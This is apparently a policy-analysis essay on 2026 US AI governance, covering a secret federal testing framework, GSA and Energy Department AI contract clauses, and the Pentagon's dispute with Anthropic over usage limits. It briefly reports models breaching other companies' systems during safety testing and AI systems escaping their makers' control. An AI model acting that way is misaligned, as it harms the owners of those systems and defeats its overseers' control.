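On June 12, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, wherever they were. Fable 5 is the publicly available version of Mythos 5 (Brennan Center, 2026). Anthropic responded by removing access for everyone.

The legal basis was shaky, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The department used a type of letter that privately tells one company it needs a licence for a particular export. It cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a few countries, including Russia and China, but applied the restriction to foreigners in general. It is also doubtful that using a model counts as exporting it. A customer sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights or code, and the department said in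 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release of it. The government could reply that a rival can copy a model's abilities by training another model on huge numbers of its answers. To the essay, this seems inconsistent with how the department treats ordinary software, which people can also reverse-engineer with enough effort. A lawsuit filed on June 23 challenges the directive, but Anthropic had taken its models down long before any court could rule.

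On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. It said the government had asked for this, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned an open launch. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes the recipients as a limited number of entities vetted by the federal government. The administration cleared a broad launch twelve days later, on July 8. This all happened before the voluntary framework existed.

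*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that OpenAI agreed to wait because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. That may well be right, but OpenAI had other reasons to cooperate. Within days of the signing, it had promised the government early access to its covered models, and Altman had said that the order "gets the balance right".

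Anthropic had shared its models for testing since 2024 and had praised the order, but this did not protect it from the June letter. People outside the testing programme also seem to have been involved in the decision. Amazon had taken concerns about Anthropic's safety to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

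In the rule given earlier for when a firm gives in, OpenAI's wait belongs in D, the cost of delay, and the threat of a shutdown belongs in F, the expected cost of refusing. If broad access to a new model earned $5 million a day, an invented figure, twelve days of limited access would cost at most $60 million, and a letter that took the model offline for a month would cost $150 million. Even with no federal sales at stake, the firm should agree to wait if it thinks refusing would bring at least a 40% chance of such a letter. A smaller chance would be enough if a shutdown also drove customers to competitors.

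### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The order gave officials until August 1 to finish the voluntary framework, and the White House said they met the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that those three companies and Meta had still not seen the final details on the morning of August 4, when the White House was due to brief them. Microsoft was among the companies that reviewed the framework that day, according to Forlini's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Nvidia staff also took part, and the discussion touched on open-source models, which anyone can download and run, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

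The White House then decided not to publish the framework. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework, which policymakers had expected to read. An official told Axios that the documents being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The framework is supposed to contain the rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property that apply when a company hands over an unreleased model, and to settle who the trusted partners are. In August it was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify.

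Companies that weren't invited have to decide whether to join a scheme without seeing its terms. Unlike their larger competitors, they can't estimate how much work it involves or how long it might delay them. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that critics warn the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start.

Meta's position is the least settled of the big American developers'. In the week of the August meeting, it became the third major lab, after Anthropic and OpenAI, to disclose that one of its models had breached another company's systems during safety testing. Such breaches are close to the order's main subject, so officials had an obvious reason to want Meta in the programme.

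The framework was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what remained unknown, including which models the framework covers. (Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two sources are not independent.) The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. At the start of November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had declined to produce key documents anyway, a few weeks after the agreement.

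### How much secrecy does testing need?

Some of the secrecy is easy to defend. If the government published its test questions and scoring rules, developers could train their models to do well on them, and the attack methods in the test could help attackers. Tillipman, among the scheme's sharpest critics, accepts this. Companies also need assurance that an unreleased model won't leak to competitors. The Congressional Research Service warns that sensitive model details held in federal systems could attract malicious actors.

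Those arguments cover the contents of the tests and the companies' own data, but it is harder to see why they would prevent a company from reading the terms on which it is supposed to hand over its model. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that usually sides with industry against regulation, objected in August that the public would not learn which companies are covered, what criteria the evaluators use or who the trusted partners are. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises a more practical problem, which is that most employees of AI labs have no security clearance. The engineers who would have to fix a model may therefore not be allowed to know what standard it failed.

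A secret threshold is also hard to correct. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* argues that any trigger, public or classified, should be only a first screen, backed by tests for dangerous abilities, checks for changes made after a model's main training, incident reporting, and authority to update the criteria. The government may be doing some of this, but researchers outside the process can't tell, so they can't point out a threshold that is set too high or is out of date.

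The NSA has a good claim to be involved because hacking is central to its work and much of what it knows about attackers is classified. Tillipman objects that an agency's skill at judging threats may not qualify it to run a standard that decides who can sell to the government. She would have CAISI publish a common method and accredit outside assessors, with the NSA contributing classified details in a confidential annex. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes a related argument for strengthening the order, which is that people should not have to rely on faith in institutions when they accept AI's high-stakes outputs. A published method would at least give a developer something to cite when it contests a result. But Tillipman's design closely resembles CMMC, whose outside assessments the Pentagon suspended three weeks after her article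 appeared.

The Congressional Research Service warns that, because the scheme is voluntary, a major developer might decline to take part. It also notes that the criteria might be too narrow, or the review too short to find the danger. The risk of a developer declining is smaller for the leading American labs, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have testing agreements. It is much larger for developers abroad and for anyone who releases a model's weights openly, because the government cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

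### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Its four layers are controls on frontier models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight (Free Press Journal, 2026, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*). The same report links Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI to the pact, so Meta has apparently accepted these commitments even though it was not part of the May testing agreements.

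Under the order, the government measures what a model can do, while under the Accord, companies examine how well they control their own models. Outside auditors and the board check the companies. The Accord could catch dangers that a hacking benchmark would miss, if the controls are good and the auditors are free to report what they find.

For now, no regulator can fine a company for breaking the Accord, and no customer can withhold payment over it. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports that the signatories left open the possibility of putting the terms into legislation later. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". By early November the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies.

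Meanwhile, the body best placed to do so was changing. On the day of the signing, Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In early October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reported. Two former officials then told the Associated Press, on condition of anonymity, that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and money.

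### Could federal purchasing make testing compulsory?

Tillipman expects government purchasing to have the effect of a licensing law, because the leading developers all want the government's business. She says requirements could be imposed through a statute, formal executive action or the terms of individual tenders, and cites FedRAMP and CMMC as precedents.

Members of Congress have introduced bills that would require models to be evaluated before release, but none had become law by early December 2026.

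The White House has used formal executive action to bring a different AI policy into federal purchasing. After Trump's 2025 order against "woke AI", the budget office issued a memo, and the Energy Department then told its contracting officers to treat compliance as material to award and payment. Executive Order 14409 does not set up a similar process for testing. Under that order, the budget office is to help with cyber directives and look for grant money for AI that detects software vulnerabilities, but there is no provision for favouring developers that participate in testing. A national security memorandum of June 5 comes closer. Under it, defence and intelligence agencies must end contracts, where lawful, with firms that show a pattern of conduct inconsistent with the memorandum's AI policies, including subcontractors. Those policies cover matters such as whether a system is reliable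 and controllable, but neither Tillipman nor the Congressional Research Service describes pre-release testing as one of them.

Individual tenders are the hardest route to observe, because thousands of contracting officers write them. In her June 23 article, Tillipman names no solicitation, contract clause or budget office memo that requires or rewards participation in the frontier-model process. The detailed reports on the framework in August and on CAISSI in November do not mention one either, so her argument is still a prediction.

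Her best reason for expecting it to come true is that an ordinary agency cannot test whether a model is good at hacking, and no official wants to be the person who chose the model behind a major breach. A developer that can say the government has already examined its model will therefore have an advantage, even if the tender never mentions testing. This is plausible, but it would be nearly impossible to detect from outside because it would appear only as a slightly higher score for low risk.

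Her historical evidence is weaker. FedRAMP and CMMC both became requirements, but a fair test would also count the federal frameworks that stayed optional. Both also had published standards, whereas a secret framework is awkward to write into a tender because US agencies have to tell bidders which factors they will be judged on. An agency could avoid this problem by asking only whether the developer participates, but a company that the White House never invited could protest that it had no chance to qualify. A developer whose models fall below the threshold also has no covered model to submit, so a tender that rewarded covered status would favour the models that the NSA considers most dangerous.

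A contracting officer who wanted to reward testing today would find the CAISI agreements easier to use. The officer could ask whether the developer gave CAISI access to the model before release. The answer is yes or no, CAISI can check it against its own records, and a company that lied would risk liability under the False Claims Act. CAISI already works with USAi under the March memorandum, so GSA would be a natural place to start. The immediate effect on the biggest labs would be small, because they already take part. The pressure would fall mainly on developers outside the programme and on contractors that build products on their models.

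Anthropic's record also complicates the idea that federal sales keep developers in the programme. Earlier in 2026, in a separate dispute, the government told its agencies to stop using the company's technology, and a court has temporarily blocked that order. Anthropic was trying to win the business back, so it still had something to gain from good relations, but it renewed its testing agreement that spring while it was in court against the government.

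## AI terms in federal and Californian contracts

Tillipman could not name a federal tender that rewards pre-release testing, but federal contracts have gained other AI terms since 2025, mostly on the ownership of government data and the political neutrality of chatbots. The Energy Department and GSA have both turned White House policy into contract text, but their terms differ greatly in force. California is using its contracts for different purposes.

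### The NIST framework in purchasing guidance

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, after Congress asked for a voluntary framework. It groups the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. A company following it assigns responsibility for AI risks, works out where a system could do harm, tests for those harms and acts on the results. The framework has no pass mark, so although an assessor can check whether a defence supplier uses two-factor authentication, there is no comparable test of whether a company manages its AI risks well enough.

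Federal officials have therefore mostly drawn on the framework to write their own rules. President Biden's 2023 order on AI directed the White House budget office to set minimum practices, based partly on NIST's framework, for government AI that affects people's rights or safety. The resulting memo of March 2024 required agencies to assess a system's impact, test it in realistic conditions and monitor it afterwards. A second memo that autumn dealt with purchasing. The duties fell on agencies, but an agency can't assess a system properly without information from the company that built it.

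President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, and the budget office replaced both memos in April 2025. The new memo on using AI, M-25-21, kept the requirements for pre-deployment testing, impact assessments and monitoring of "high-impact" systems. The new memo on buying AI, M-25-22, put more weight on American products and on avoiding dependence on one vendor. The administration kept NIST's framework, but in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 it told NIST to remove the references to misinformation, diversity programmes and climate change. NIST can make such edits without the process required for a regulation, and the edits would apply to later contracts that cite the framework.

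In March 2026, GSA's draft contract clause *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have required suppliers to provide, on request, documentation "consistent with NIST AI Risk Management Framework guidelines", such as a system card, in which a developer describes a model's abilities, tests and limits. But GSA asked only for "existing commercial documentation", so a supplier that had never used the framework might have met the requirement with documents it had already published.

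### From the "woke AI" order to a contract clause

Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which Trump signed on July 23, 2025, started a more forceful chain. It covers large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. Its rationale is that ideological bias makes AI less accurate, and its best-known example is a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures when asked for pictures of them. Trump accepted in the order that the government should hesitate to regulate AI in the private market, but argued that as a buyer it has a duty not to pay for models that sacrifice truthfulness.

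Agencies may therefore buy only LLMs that meet two "unbiased AI principles". The truth-seeking principle requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The neutrality principle forbids developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Under the order, a supplier pays to decommission its system if the agency ends the contract because the supplier did not correct a breach.

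On December 11, 2025, the budget office issued memo M-26-04, which gave agencies instructions for carrying out the order. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. They had to ask suppliers for an acceptable use policy, a model or system card, guidance for users and a way for users to report bad answers. The budget office advised against demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights. Large developers already publish most of the requested documents.

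On May 8, 2026, the Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter* (2026) applied the memo to that department's contracts. The department's contracting officers must treat compliance as material to award and payment, and the clause also applies to subcontractors at every tier. Contractors run nearly all of the department's national laboratories, so a developer that sells a model to one of those contractors could have to promise that the model is unbiased, even if the developer never deals with the department.

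Going from presidential order to contract clause took less than ten months, compared with nearly six years for CMMC. The Energy Department relies on the supplier's promise and the threat of the False Claims Act instead of inspections. That threat is hard to measure because materiality is uncertain after *Escobar*, and because people disagree about what counts as bias, which would make it hard for a prosecutor to show that a supplier's promise was knowingly false. The clause probably affects cautious companies most, if their lawyers dislike signing a promise they can't test.

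### Two drafts of a government-wide clause

GSA's clause could reach many more suppliers, because agencies across the government buy through its contracts. The best known is the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of companies with terms negotiated in advance. When GSA updates the Schedule, it can put a new clause into thousands of contracts at once.

GSA released its first draft of clause 552.239-7001 on March 6, 2026. After strong criticism, it published a second draft on June 17 in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) and invited comments until August 3. The table is based on GSA's March text and a comparison in Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026).

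| | March draft | June draft |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any AI that a contractor supplies or uses in performing the contract | LLMs that process government data, except those built into common commercial products or incidental to the contract |
| Incident reporting | Within 72 hours of discovery, then daily updates | The same |
| Government testing | At any time, with benchmarks that GSA need not disclose | The same, but GSA must disclose them if it penalises a supplier for bias |
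| Suppliers' safety restrictions | The system must not refuse requests because of the supplier's own policies | Ban on refusals removed |
| Remedies | Suspension of use; uncapped decommissioning costs for breaching the unbiased AI principles | Suspension of use; decommissioning costs capped at a percentage of contract value |

The June draft covered a narrower range of AI than the March version, but it would have applied to all GSA-administered contracts, not only those under the Schedule. It might have applied to a consultant who used a chatbot to prepare a report for an agency, even if the agency had not bought any AI.

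The ban on refusals in the March draft drew some of the sharpest criticism. The draft gave GSA a licence to use the system for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing requests on the basis of the supplier's "discretionary policies". The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, saw this as an attempt to prevent a repeat of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on use. EFF's *Tech Nonprofits to Feds* (2026) argued that companies would have to disable their safety guardrails.

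GSA's draft did not require suppliers to retrain a model or alter its weights, so any refusals the model had learned in training could have stayed. This did not protect a supplier's usage rules or the separate filters that block certain questions. Some frontier developers rely on such filters to stop their models from helping with biological weapons. The draft restricted the guardrails that suppliers could apply, but it also required them to report within seven days any change that materially weakened a model's safety guardrails.

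In June GSA removed the ban and limited its licence to the work defined in the contract and the product's ordinary commercial features. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) also describes a new requirement that GSA give written notice and a chance to fix the problem before it could terminate a contract for cause.

The political terms, by contrast, became stricter. In March, suppliers had to make "commercial efforts" to follow the unbiased AI principles, but in June they had to ensure compliance. Pullin and colleagues, who advise contractors, warned that a reseller could no longer excuse a biased answer by pointing to the developer's commercial practices, including its content-moderation rules. So although GSA had stopped directly overriding suppliers' safety policies, an official who thought a refusal showed political bias could still have treated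 it as a breach.

### What the comments changed

GSA received more than 75 comments on its AI clause over the summer. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia had major objections, including to the possible exclusion of open-source AI. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the clause.

The most detailed complaints came from companies that build on models they didn't make. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of firms that sell commercial products to the government, set them out in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). An integrator that sells an agency a tool built on another company's LLM can't see that model's training data or change its weights. It could follow every instruction on configuration and still owe decommissioning costs because the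 underlying model gave a biased answer. The association also argued that no LLM could meet a flat requirement to be truthful, since all of them sometimes make things up.

GSA gave ground on several of these points in the final text, which it released at the end of September:

- The supplier must use "reasonable efforts" to make its LLM accurate and objective. The requirement to be neutral and nonpartisan has gone, along with the ban on embedding ideological judgments.
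- Suppliers must report material violations of the clause within 72 hours. The June draft had called for a report on any known non-adherence, however trivial.
- Obligations flow down only to subcontractors that handle government data, as Nvidia had urged.
- The clause no longer covers AI that a contractor uses only on its own internal systems.

The association did not get the wider exemption it had requested for commercial products with built-in AI. The clause now expressly covers AI-enabled document and productivity tools (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

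GSA's March draft banned foreign AI outright. The software industry group BSA asked GSA to drop its limits on foreign open-source components, and got part of what it wanted. Under the final clause, contractors need not pass the foreign-control requirements down to open-source components or to models whose weights, code and training data are all public. Models with only their weights public don't qualify.

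Another change came from Tillipman. Both drafts protected information that revealed the "government usage context", but GSA had never defined the phrase. According to an essay in Lawfare, the phrase helps determine what vendors may do with what they learn from federal use of their products. For example, if an agency's prompts showed a sudden interest in one foreign port, together they could reveal what the agency is planning, even if no single prompt were secret. At a GSA hearing in July, Tillipman proposed a test for such cases, and the final definition closely resembles it.

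GSA capped decommissioning costs at 25% of the affected order, so a supplier that loses a $4 million order would owe at most $1 million in such costs. The cap does not limit damages under the False Claims Act. GSA may also now suspend use of an LLM at any time, whereas under the June draft a suspension lasted only until the supplier had fixed the problem.

As a result, Energy's terms are stricter than GSA's, though both agencies are carrying out the same presidential order. GSA asks only for reasonable efforts, which a supplier can document and a prosecutor would find harder to disprove. A company that sells the same model to both has to plan for Energy's terms.

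The clause took effect on October 19, 2026, as a class deviation, a departure from GSA's own regulations for a whole category of contracts. Contracting officers can also add it to existing contracts. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, GSA planned to include it in a Schedule update on November 6. A formal rulemaking with public comment is supposed to follow, but as of October GSA had set no dates for it. Until there is a formal rule, GSA could rescind the clause by memo, much as the Pentagon suspended the outside assessments in CMMC.

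### California's certifications

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order on AI suppliers on March 30, 2026, three weeks after GSA published its first draft. The order gave state agencies 120 days to recommend new certifications for companies that want state contracts. Companies would have to attest to and explain their safeguards against harmful bias, violations of civil rights and free speech, and the spread of illegal content such as child sexual abuse material. The order did not itself add terms to any contract.

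Newsom presented his order as a response to the federal government's retreat from protections against AI's harms. The order directed the state to make its own assessment when the federal government labels a company a supply-chain risk, so that California could keep buying from a firm that federal agencies had dropped. Trump's order was meant to remove what he saw as political distortion from the models that federal agencies buy.

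A Californian certification might be easier to enforce than the federal principles, depending on how officials word it. Whether a company has a procedure for detecting child abuse images is a factual question, and a supplier that knowingly lied about one could face damages under California's False Claims Act. But "harmful bias" is no easier to define than "ideological judgment". If a developer adjusted a model to stop it ranking women's job applications lower than men's, a Californian official could count the change as a safeguard against bias, while a federal official could see an ideological judgment in it. A company selling to both governments would have to defend the change to each of them.

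### Buyer protection and political aims

Critics of GSA's approach object that suppliers must accept a political test along with terms giving agencies control of their own data, which hardly anyone disputes. EFF raised this objection to the March draft, saying it went far beyond the goal of ideologically neutral AI, and asked GSA to start over. Some of the concern remains because the final text still lets GSA test an LLM for "unsolicited ideological content" without defining the phrase. Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, said the phrase could be code for refusing to work with companies over content that officials dislike (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). An official who suspended a model for political reasons could cite safety or accuracy instead, and the supplier would have trouble proving otherwise.

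One reply to the critics is that governments have long used purchasing to pursue policy, often appropriately, as EFF itself accepts. Section 508, for example, uses it to benefit disabled people. Buyers also have an ordinary interest in accurate answers, and a chatbot slanted in either direction would serve a benefits office badly. GSA also had limited freedom, because Executive Order 14319 still requires agencies to buy only models that follow its principles. Tillipman greeted the removal of most of the "unbiased AI" language with "Hallelujah" and thinks the changes show how unworkable the requirement was. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another critic of the drafts, said the final version left less room for political abuse, though an official could still try to coerce a vendor.

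This answers the claim that politics has no place in purchasing, but not the complaint about vagueness. Trump's assurance that the order leaves the private market alone is also weaker than it looks, because federal requirements can spread to private buyers, as happened with Section 508. A narrow requirement that suppliers can test for themselves does less harm if it spreads than one whose meaning depends on the official applying it. By that standard, GSA's revisions are an improvement, and the Energy Department's clause is the more worrying of the two.

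### Terms that touch on dangerous capabilities

Neither GSA draft required a developer to check, before release, whether its model could help someone build a weapon or break into computer systems. Most of the terms protect government data. Suppliers may not train models on it for other customers, must keep it apart from other clients' data, and must delete it when the contract ends. The incident reports serve the same purpose, since GSA took its definition of an incident from a federal information-security law that covers threats to information and computer systems. A supplier would probably not have had to report a model that gave a user instructions for making a pathogen, because no data would have leaked. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement asked GSA to define AI incidents as a separate category, to spare its members duplicate reports. A separate definition could also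 have covered dangerous behaviour by the model itself.

Three terms come closer to frontier safety. GSA can run automated tests for "safety" and any other factors it chooses, which could include hacking or biology. Suppliers must tell the government within seven days about changes that materially weaken a model's guardrails. A request for documentation may also produce a system card, in which frontier developers often report tests for dangerous abilities. None of these terms lets GSA delay a model's release.

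Under the March draft, suppliers were to make a reasonable effort to give agencies 30 days with a major new version before it replaced a model already in government use. Although this resembled pre-release evaluation, the 30 days did not have to come before public release, so the new version could already have been on public sale for months.

California's planned certifications deal with illegal content, bias and civil rights, and the order does not ask companies to test for dangerous capabilities either.

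GSA could still use its testing right for that purpose, with help from CAISI. If a model then proved dangerous, GSA could suspend federal use of it, but the clause would not let GSA stop the developer from selling it to others.

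## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on use

GSA's AI clause does not restrict a developer's private sales, but in February 2026 the Pentagon tried to restrict Anthropic's. The company had refused to let the military use its Claude models for two purposes. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by declaring Anthropic a risk to national security and telling military contractors to stop doing business with it. Officials had previously used purchasing power to make suppliers adopt accessibility and cybersecurity safeguards, whereas here they used it to pressure a supplier to drop some of its own.

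### Two limits and an ultimatum

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of the dispute. In it, Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic on largely undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for Top Secret work, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

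Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its public terms and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But they always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which broadly means weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. Both limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon used its models.

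In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Hegseth made that demand general policy in a memo on January 9, 2026. According to Tillipman, the memo gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" wording into the department's AI contracts. It also told them to use models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. She reads this as covering safeguards inside a model as well as contract terms.

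Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On February 24 Hegseth met its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to drop those as well. If it still refused, Hegseth said, he would designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential. Amodei refused publicly on February 26.

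Shortly before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred anyone doing business with the military from "any commercial activity" with the company. GSA removed Claude from its USAi platform, and the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs cut off access within a week. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's post.

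Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. Emil Michael, the under secretary whose four-page memo justified it, emailed Amodei the next morning about a new contract draft and said the two sides were "very close". On March 5 the Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

### Who decides how the military uses a model?

The government argues that the buyer of a lawful product decides how to use it. Laws already restrict surveillance and the use of force, and officials, unlike a software vendor, answer to the public for military decisions. Hegseth told Amodei that no supplier would hold a veto over the Pentagon.

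Michael's best evidence was his account of a December 2025 meeting, where he said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either limit. If that account is right, the objection is serious, because a commander in the middle of an operation can't wait for a vendor to answer a call. Michael also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, although Amodei later assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

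Anthropic's reasons were partly technical. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. The company also believed that AI made forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. It considered the limits essential to its founding purpose. Amodei accepted that military decisions belong to the military, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

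The weapons limit resembles a manufacturer's refusal to approve a product for a use it can't handle, and Anthropic probably knows more than its customers about where its models fail. The surveillance limit rests more on a judgement that the law is inadequate, which a company has no special authority to make. Tillipman would leave such questions to Congress and the courts rather than have either side settle them through a contract.

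### What a supply chain risk designation does

Hegseth used two statutes. Congress passed the older one, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010 because it feared attacks on military systems through the global technology industry. The statute defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system, such as one used to command forces. The Secretary must consult officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress. He can then exclude the company from purchases for those systems, as a contractor or subcontractor.

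The other statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It normally gives the company notice and a chance to respond, but the Pentagon acted immediately, citing urgent national security grounds.

A designation affects other firms through their contracts. The March 5 order required officials to write the ban into all current and future defence contracts, so a company that sells the military a product built on Claude must replace Claude or lose the work. The Justice Department told Lin that the § 3252 designation went no further. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, the Justice Department said contractors could still use Claude for other customers, and could use it under a general licence to write software for the Pentagon unless the Pentagon separately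 told them not to.

Customers reacted to Hegseth's post, which had gone much further. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* reported that, according to Anthropic's lawyer, at least 100 customers, from drug companies to financial technology firms, had asked to pause or cancel their contracts. Lin's later, milder account describes more than 100 business customers contacting the company with fears and doubts. But one partner with a multimillion-dollar Anthropic contract switched to a competitor's model for its FDA work, which was unrelated to weapons.

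Anthropic estimated that full enforcement would reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Nobody can test that forecast, because Lin blocked most of the measures within a month. The government pointed out that the company's revenue grew in the spring, but the growth came after her order.

In the earlier rule for when a firm gives in, the $200 million agreement belongs in G, the profit from government sales, although $200 million is a ceiling on revenue and the profit would be smaller. The threatened billions belong in F, the expected cost of refusing. Anthropic knew about the threat by February 24 and refused anyway. It may have expected the courts to stop Hegseth, or thought that giving in would drive away staff and customers, which would make S, the value of compliance with other buyers, negative. Some consumers rewarded the refusal. Tillipman reports that a boycott of OpenAI helped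 push Claude to the top of Apple's App Store.

### The limits on contract pressure

Anthropic sued on March 9 in two courts, because the statutes have different routes for review.

| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
| Target | § 3252 designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's post | § 4713 designation |
| First ruling | March 26: Lin blocked all three measures | April 8: judges refused to pause the designation |
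| Main ruling | August 27: for Anthropic on most claims | September 25: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |

Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier, and the dispute was over how it may treat one it rejects. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that contractors, like public employees, have some protection against losing government work because of what they say. Judges weigh the contractor's speech on matters of public concern against the government's interests as a buyer.

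The government has less leeway when it acts as a regulator. A company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. Officials must then prove that they would have done the same without the speech.

Lin applied this stricter test because a government-wide ban and a threat to private customers go far beyond ending a contract, though she thought Anthropic would win under either test. She relied heavily on the government's own words, including Michael's memo, which listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen. The same two limits had applied for two years without the Pentagon treating them as a security risk.

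The government replied that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. This is more plausible than Lin allowed. Hegseth had tied his threat to the contract terms, and the punishment came around the deadline he had set, so the timing fits a penalty for refusing as well as one for speaking out.

But penalizing a company for refusing raises a separate legal problem, because § 3252 concerns sabotage. Lin held that a company does not become a potential adversary by being stubborn in an open contract negotiation. Government lawyers also conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity".

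Lin also found procedural failures. Hegseth sent six identical letters to congressional committees without discussing any less intrusive measure. Anthropic had no chance to respond before the government acted, and Lin thought a response would have cleared up a basic mistake. Michael had warned that the company might disable or alter Claude during an operation, but undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it.

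The D.C. Circuit judges deferred much more to the Pentagon. When they refused to pause the designation in April, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in the military's AI supply during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that in September Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a risk covered by the 2018 law. They also rejected the retaliation claim. Katsas warned that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

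One source of the disagreement is how much testing can reassure the Pentagon. Lin stressed that the Pentagon tests every new Claude model and decides when to deploy it. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that Katsas answered a similar point at the May hearing by saying that AI would be "totally different" in three months. Rao called the technology a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

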